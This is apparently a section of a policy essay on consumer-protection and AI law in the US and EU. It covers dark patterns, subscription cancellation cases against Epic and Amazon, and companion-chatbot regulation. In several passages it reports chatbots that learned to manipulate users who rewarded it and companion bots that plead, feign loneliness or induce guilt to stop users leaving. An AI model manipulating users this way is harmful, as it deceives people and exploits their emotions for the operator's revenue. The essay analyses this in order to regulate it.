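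Short experiments may understate the effects of companion chatbots. Someone who talks to a companion every evening gives it hundreds of chances to renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Averages can also hide effects on a small group. Chatbots trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate only the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation, and a sample of 200 people would contain about four such users. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over humans held in 45 of 49 subgroups, but those subgroups can't represent people who are isolated or in crisis.

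Ethics boards stop researchers from causing serious harm, so the stakes in these experiments have to be small or invented. Akbulut and colleagues could not let Gemini persuade anyone to take a dangerous supplement, so they had participants give up part of a bonus for a product that did not exist. Afterwards, they explained the experiment in a video and used a quiz to check that participants had understood. The EU's AI Act prohibits some manipulative systems only if they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Such an experiment can show that a chatbot changes small decisions, but a regulator would still have to argue that the chatbot could change large ones.

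Dana's company could learn much more using existing methods. It could remove the plea for a random half of the customers who ask to cancel, then compare the two groups by how many customers leave, how much those who stay go on to pay, and how many of them say six months later that they are glad they stayed.

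## Regulators from subscription traps to chatbots, 2018 to 2026

A regulator can rarely run that kind of experiment. It has to show that a design broke a particular law, usually using screenshots, complaints and the company's own documents. In June 2018 the Norwegian Consumer Council, a government-funded consumer body, published *Deceived by Design*, a report on how Facebook, Google and Microsoft steered people towards sharing their data. Hardly any law mentioned dark patterns then, and most cases since have relied on much older laws against misleading and unfair business practices.

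### What the FTC has to prove

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to mislead. It considers the overall impression, so accurate small print does not excuse a misleading screen.

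Congress wrote the unfairness test into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The test can cover a design that misleads nobody. In a 1980 statement, the FTC said that a small loss to many people can count as substantial injury, but that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

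The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) also covers online subscriptions. A company that keeps charging people until they cancel must disclose the terms clearly before it takes their billing details, get their express informed consent, and give them "simple mechanisms" for stopping the charges. The FTC can seek civil penalties under ROSCA, which it generally can't do for a first breach of Section 5.

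In September 2022, sixteen years after Fogg had warned the agency about persuasion profiling, FTC staff published *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light*. The report groups designs by the legal problem they raise: creating false beliefs, hiding or delaying important information, leading to unauthorised charges, and obscuring privacy choices. It created no new law, but it sensibly advised companies running A/B tests to check whether a design affects people's understanding of the terms as well as whether it raises sales.

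### Epic Games and Amazon Prime

In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes the online game Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million to settle two cases. Of this, $275 million was a penalty for breaking a children's privacy law, and $245 million was for refunds to players in the FTC's case about dark patterns.

The FTC alleged that Fortnite's buttons were so confusing and inconsistent that a single press could buy something by accident. Players incurred charges when they woke the game from sleep mode or pressed a button next to the one for previewing an item. Epic also locked the accounts of people who disputed charges with their card companies. The FTC treated the charges as unfair because players lost money, could not avoid a purchase they did not know they were making, and gained nothing from it. Its evidence included more than a million user complaints and repeated warnings from Epic employees.

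The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over its Prime membership. According to the complaint, some shoppers joined without realising it, because the button that completed their purchase did not clearly state that it also started a subscription. Cancelling online took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon's staff called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC also quoted internal documents in which employees described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world" and unwanted sign-ups as "an unspoken cancer".

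Amazon had agreed in July 2022 to let European Prime members cancel in two clicks, after the Norwegian Consumer Council and other groups complained. It kept the longer American process until April 2023. The two-click process in Europe weakens any argument that the extra pages were necessary.

Shortly before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, and left the jury to decide whether the six-click cancellation process was too long. Days into the trial, before the jury reached a verdict, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers, an average of about $43 each. It also agreed to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

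In both cases the FTC used documents showing what the company knew, although neither an unfairness claim nor a ROSCA claim requires proof of intent. These documents make it hard for a company to claim that customers understood what they were doing. A company that lets a model learn retention tactics on its own may have no such documents.

### Click-to-cancel and California's consent rule

In October 2024 the FTC tried to replace arguments about clicks with a general "click-to-cancel" rule, which required companies to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. If a customer had signed up without talking to a representative, the company could not make her talk to one, whether a person or a chatbot, to cancel. An earlier draft had also restricted sales pitches to departing customers, but the FTC dropped that part.

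A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect. The FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, which the law requires for any rule with an annual economic effect above $100 million. The court did not decide whether the rule was good policy or whether the FTC could adopt it by the proper procedure. In December 2025 the agency invited comments on a petition to restart the rulemaking.

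California has gone further than federal law in one respect. Under its privacy statute, "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent". The statute counts a user interface as a dark pattern if someone "designed or manipulated" it in a way that substantially undermines people's autonomy, decision-making or choice. Under the state's regulations, the company's intent is only one factor, and failing to act after learning of such an effect counts against the company.

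Under this rule, the California agency does not have to prove how much money anyone lost, because a company without valid consent had no permission to use the data. In March 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500 to settle a case that partly concerned its cookie controls, which required two steps to refuse tracking and one to accept it. But the rule covers consent to the use of personal information, so it would not help someone who only wants to cancel a subscription.

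California's separate law on automatic renewals covers customers who try to cancel online. Since July 2025, a business may show them a discount or explain what they would lose, but it must keep a direct cancel button next to the offer.

### Three overlapping laws in Europe

The EU's main consumer law in this area is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Under it, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive also bans misleading practices, and aggressive ones that use harassment, coercion or undue influence. To assess whether a practice is aggressive, authorities must consider any "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract.

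EU law banned one kind of guilt trip long before companies had chatbots that could use it. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she does not buy the product.

EU data protection law requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and as easy to withdraw as to give. Regulators have used this law together with rules on cookies to impose large fines. On 31 December 2021 the French data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because visitors could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them.

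The Digital Services Act is the only one of the three with an article about deceptive interfaces. Article 25 bars online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. But it applies only to platforms, meaning services that store users' content and spread it to the public, and it exempts small companies. It also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers.

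These exclusions remove most of the obvious cases, since the directive covers sales to consumers and data protection law covers requests for their data. The remaining cases are narrower. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks deceived users about whether anyone had verified an account. It has also accused Meta, in preliminary findings, of using dark patterns in its tools for reporting illegal content.

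### The website sweeps

Regulators check many websites at once in exercises called sweeps, in which officials go through sites by hand with a common list.

| Sweep | What officials examined | At least one dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| EU consumer authorities, published January 2023 | 399 online shops | 148 (37%) |
| International consumer network, published July 2024 | 642 websites and apps selling subscriptions | 75.7% |
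| International privacy network, published July 2024 | 1,010 websites and apps | 97% |

The figures differ so much mainly because the sweeps checked for different practices. The first looked for fake countdown timers (found in 42 shops), designs that pushed people towards particular choices (54) and hidden information (70). Officials in the third also counted privacy policies that were too long or hard to read, a common fault but a weak example of a dark pattern.

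The privacy sweep is the most relevant to Dana because officials tried to delete accounts. They found that 35% of the websites and apps repeatedly prompted users to reconsider deleting their accounts, and 42% used emotionally charged language around privacy choices. Like the 2019 crawl, a sweep can show how common a design is among the sites examined, but not whether each use of it is illegal. To bring a case, an authority has to apply the full legal test to each company.

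### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a broader law, the *Digital Fairness Act*, on 11 November 2026. It would repeal the 2005 directive and carry over its substance into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. The Commission argues that the directive was written when the market had no subscription-based digital services or attention economy.

The change of form also affects enforcement, because the Commission wants to investigate some cross-border cases itself and can do so only under rules that apply directly, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. In those cases it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

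Article 10 would ban online interfaces designed, organised or operated "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but would apply to every trader with an online interface and would not have the same exclusions. An annex would ban ten dark patterns in all circumstances, and the Commission could add more without a new law. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* lists the ten from a leaked draft. They include making cancellation disproportionately harder than signing up, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and constantly pressing people to change a decision they have made.

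This would make proof much easier, because an official who found a blacklisted design would no longer have to show that it distorted anyone's behaviour. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) points out that many of these designs were probably illegal already, but spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups that had lobbied for stronger rules.

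The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026). Someone who stays in a chat because the chatbot hints that it has one more thing to say has therefore made a decision that consumer law can protect, even though she has bought nothing.

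The proposal is less strict about addictive design. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) identifies it and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers features such as autoplay, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions, but mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the result to resemble cookie banners, with confusing settings that people come to resent. That seems likely unless the switch is very prominent, since few people in the cookie experiments looked past the first page.

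As of early December 2026, this is only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply twelve months after the final law enters into force.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The first EU rule aimed directly at manipulation by AI is already in force. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has prohibited certain AI systems outright, and companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority has to establish several things:

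1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. The objective or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

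Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It too applies only when the harm is significant.

The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. Under them, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and authorities should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, and whether small effects add up. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking falls outside the ban, because the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm. This fits the text of the act, but it means a company may bypass someone's reason if the result is good for them. In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, Article 5 requires an outcome harm as well as a process harm.

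In July 2025, the Commission published a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, the large models that other products are built on. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable of these models, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a company must always assess. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for the same four risks.

The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the act. The definition fits a propaganda campaign much better than a chatbot that talks subscribers out of cancelling, unless the chatbot operates on a very large scale.

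### Laws for companion chatbots

American regulators focused mainly on companion chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about them. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how they develop characters, and how they test for harm before and after release, especially harm to children. The FTC can issue such orders without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The questions are well chosen because the answers would show what a company rewarded and what it knew, which outsiders can't learn from the chats.

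California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first state laws on companion chatbots. It covers AI systems that can meet "a user's social needs" and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind her every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

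An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to engage more. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, so the law mostly covers disclosure and crisis procedures. Disclosure may not help much, since it did not weaken the effect of a chatbot's agreement with users in experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

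Other states followed in 2026. By the end of July, more than 30 states had considered almost 100 chatbot bills and 16 had passed laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). The states acted despite a White House executive order discouraging burdensome state laws on AI. The order made an exception for child safety, so several states focused on minors.

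Washington State's HB 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, includes a provision similar to the one California removed. When users are minors, operators of companion chatbots must take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The law's examples include excessive praise, prompting a user to return for emotional support, and simulating loneliness or guilt when the user wants to end a conversation or delete an account. These examples closely resemble the replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

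The European Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Article 14 would require companies to avoid features and "system behaviors" that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" in minors (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). It would cover general chatbots as well as companions. Companies would have to assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, and all but the smallest would have to keep monitoring it.

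The article would also stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Roeingh gives the example of a child who mentioned suicidal thoughts the evening before. Without the exception, the chatbot couldn't use this information and could miss an emergency. But to know what matters for safety, a company has to keep and examine much of what the child has said.

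JCOTS argues that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy, because people also turn to general assistants for emotional support. This is a reasonable criticism of SB 243's definition, although the definition can cover general assistants that are able to sustain a relationship. The criticism applies more strongly to the law's exception for customer service, where a company has the most to gain from making customers feel guilty.

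### The cancellation case under each rule

The table shows how each rule applies to Dana's two ways of cancelling, the buried link and the pleading chatbot, assuming she is an adult.

| Rule | Buried link | Pleading chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| FTC deception | Yes, if reasonable customers conclude that they can't cancel online | Only if they are likely to believe the software will be lonely, and this affects what they do |
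| FTC unfairness | Probably, if many people keep paying | Doubtful, if she can simply repeat her request |
| ROSCA | Probably, since the mechanism isn't simple | Yes if she has to argue her way out, doubtful if one more message is enough |
| Click-to-cancel rule (struck down) | Yes, if she joined more easily | Yes, if she joined without a chatbot and has no other way to leave |
| California's consent rule | No, except for consent to data use | No, except for consent to data use |
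| California's renewal law | Yes | Yes, if no cancel button stays in view |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No, because consumer law covers it | No, for the same reason |
| EU directive of 2005 | Yes, as an onerous barrier | Possibly, as a misleading claim or undue influence |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Yes | Probably, especially if it pleads repeatedly |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, because an ordinary web page is not an AI system | Very unlikely, because $12 a month is not significant harm |
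| SB 243 | No | No ban on pleading |
| HB 2225 and the KIDS Act | No | Only if she were a minor |

Most consumer laws easily cover the buried link, and regulators have applied them to subscriptions for years. The FTC, for example, sued Uber in April 2025, alleging that cancelling its subscription could take 23 screens and 32 actions.

The chatbot is a harder case under American law because Dana can see what it is doing. If she can cancel by typing one more sentence, a company can argue that she could reasonably have avoided paying for another month, and that her guilt is an emotional harm of the kind the FTC does not ordinarily count. The FTC could answer that many customers lose real money, and that a plea that works on thousands of them is not so easy to avoid. It would need good data on how many people stay because of the plea. The extra seconds of chat that De Freitas and colleagues measured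 after a begging reply would not be enough.

The deception route looks better. The plea includes the factual claim that the software will be lonely, which is almost certainly false. But the FTC would have to show that reasonable adults are likely to take that claim literally and act on it. People can feel guilty about a plea they don't believe, so a company could admit that the plea works and still deny that it deceives anyone.

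European consumer law has a closer match in its blacklisted claim about a trader's livelihood, which shows that an appeal to pity can be unfair without further proof. But that ban doesn't cover a chatbot that claims to be lonely, and an authority can't extend the blacklist by analogy. It would have to argue undue influence, which requires the company to exploit a position of power. That is plausible if the user has confided in a companion chatbot for a year, but much less so if they opened the chat to cancel.

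The AI Act covers Dana's chatbot least well, although it is the only one of these laws whose main test is about manipulative AI. Its requirement of significant harm prevents very large fines for trivial cases. It also lets a company take small amounts from millions of people with little risk under Article 5, unless an authority accepts that small effects add up. Ordinary consumer law has to deal with those cases.

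### Behaviour that nobody planned

Laws that test for an effect still apply even if no employee wrote the plea and the chatbot learned it from ratings or novels. A regulator that can prove the effect doesn't need to know which stage of training produced it. The FTC's deception test depends on what a reasonable customer is likely to believe, and ROSCA's test depends on whether cancelling is simple. California's regulations treat intent as one factor, and the KIDS Act would cover "system behaviors" as well as features.

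Roeingh sees a possible gap because Article 14 of the KIDS Act does not expressly mention model training. The omission may matter less than it seems, since a company that must avoid a behaviour has to avoid it whatever the cause, and may have to change its training to do so. The bigger difficulty is predicting which behaviour will make a child dependent after several months.

Wording about purpose is less reliable. Article 5(1)(a) applies to an objective "or the effect", which seems to cover accidents, but it also requires "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques. On a narrow reading, a technique that nobody chose can't be purposeful. In its guidelines, the Commission takes a broader view and recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques without its provider intending this, because its training data contained many examples or because manipulation won good ratings from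 people. This matches what Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover would have a strong reason to argue for the narrow reading.

HB 2225 mixes the two approaches. One of its examples, simulated loneliness, describes what the chatbot does, so an investigator can check for it in a transcript. Another covers praise designed to foster attachment, and a company could reply that it did not design the praise for that purpose.

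No court seems to have settled whether a chatbot's replies are part of an interface. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer's attributes fit the plea, but a court has to apply the words of the statute. The Digital Services Act defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps, and a chatbot is software. Article 25 and the proposed Article 10 cover how a company operates an interface as well as how it designs one, so under that wording a company that keeps running a chatbot it knows to be manipulative has little defence. California's phrase, a user interface "designed or manipulated" with a certain effect, is easier to limit to screens that somebody laid out.

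Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act avoids these problems by regulating the company's incentives. It covers AI agents that make contracts for consumers. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has told it to act alone. The law firm William Fry calls this a duty of loyalty in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). An authority would only have to prove that the provider had such a conflict and that the agent didn't get the consumer's confirmation, not that the agent manipulated anyone or that anyone intended it to. The company behind Dana's chatbot has an equally clear interest in her $12, but the rule wouldn't cover the chatbot because it makes no contracts for her.

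Even under a good effect test, a sweep is a poor way to collect evidence about a chatbot. If the chatbot pleads with one customer in ten not to cancel, an official who tries to cancel once will probably miss it, and the company may be able to show a hundred transcripts with no pleading.

### Vagueness and speech

Technology companies object that these laws are too vague to follow. Apple, Google and TikTok also told the Commission that EU law already dealt with the harms the Digital Fairness Act is meant to address, an argument that EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* rejects. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, makes both complaints in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026). It warns that a ban on repeatedly asking people to reconsider could also prohibit reminders to switch on extra login security or check privacy settings.

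That is a good example, and the final text should deal with it. An exception should not be hard to write, because a security reminder protects the user, while a third request to keep a subscription protects the company's income. The complaint about overlap is less convincing. Existing law already covered many dark patterns, but three-quarters of the subscription sites in the 2024 sweep still had at least one.

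CCIA also objects to the proposal's definition of vulnerable consumers, which includes people whose judgement is impaired by misfortune or other serious circumstances. It argues that companies would have to monitor users and process sensitive data to find out who is vulnerable. This is a real burden for a shop that knows nothing about its visitors, but users of a companion chatbot often tell it that they are lonely. Domínguez de Olazábal argues that exhaustion, money trouble or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. This suggests that it would be simpler for companies not to plead with any of their customers, since they would then have no need to find out which ones are vulnerable.

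Amazon argued that ROSCA was too vague to give it fair notice of what the law required, but a judge rejected this in 2024, before the case went to trial. A related concern led California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to veto a bill in October 2025 that was stricter than SB 243, which he signed the same day. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless it was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, and Newsom feared this might amount to a total ban. Developers cannot predict every reply a chatbot will give, so they may be unable to meet a duty to rule out a harm. They can meet a duty to take reasonable measures, as in Washington's law, though it is less certain what that duty requires.

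The objection about speech is stronger in the United States, where the First Amendment limits government regulation of what people and companies express. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so cases like Amazon's raise little difficulty. But a law against expressing loneliness or giving too much praise would restrict speech because of its content, and courts usually examine such laws very strictly.

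Supporters reply that these laws regulate how a product works. JCOTS, for example, advises legislators to target design features rather than content. This advice makes sense for a break reminder or a memory that switches off, but it is harder to apply to a plea, because the design feature is what the chatbot tells the user.

Courts have barely begun to decide whether dark patterns and chatbot output are protected speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court reviewing a California children's privacy law that restricted dark patterns found it unclear whether they are protected speech at all. It sent the issue back to the lower court, which blocked the law again in 2025 in a wider ruling. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against the company behind Character.ai over her son's suicide, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech.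 The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

Washington would have a better chance of defending a narrower law that banned only false statements of emotion made to keep a paying customer from cancelling, because it could defend the ban as an ordinary rule against deceptive selling. That law would protect Dana, but not a teenager whose free companion chatbot tells him it will miss him.
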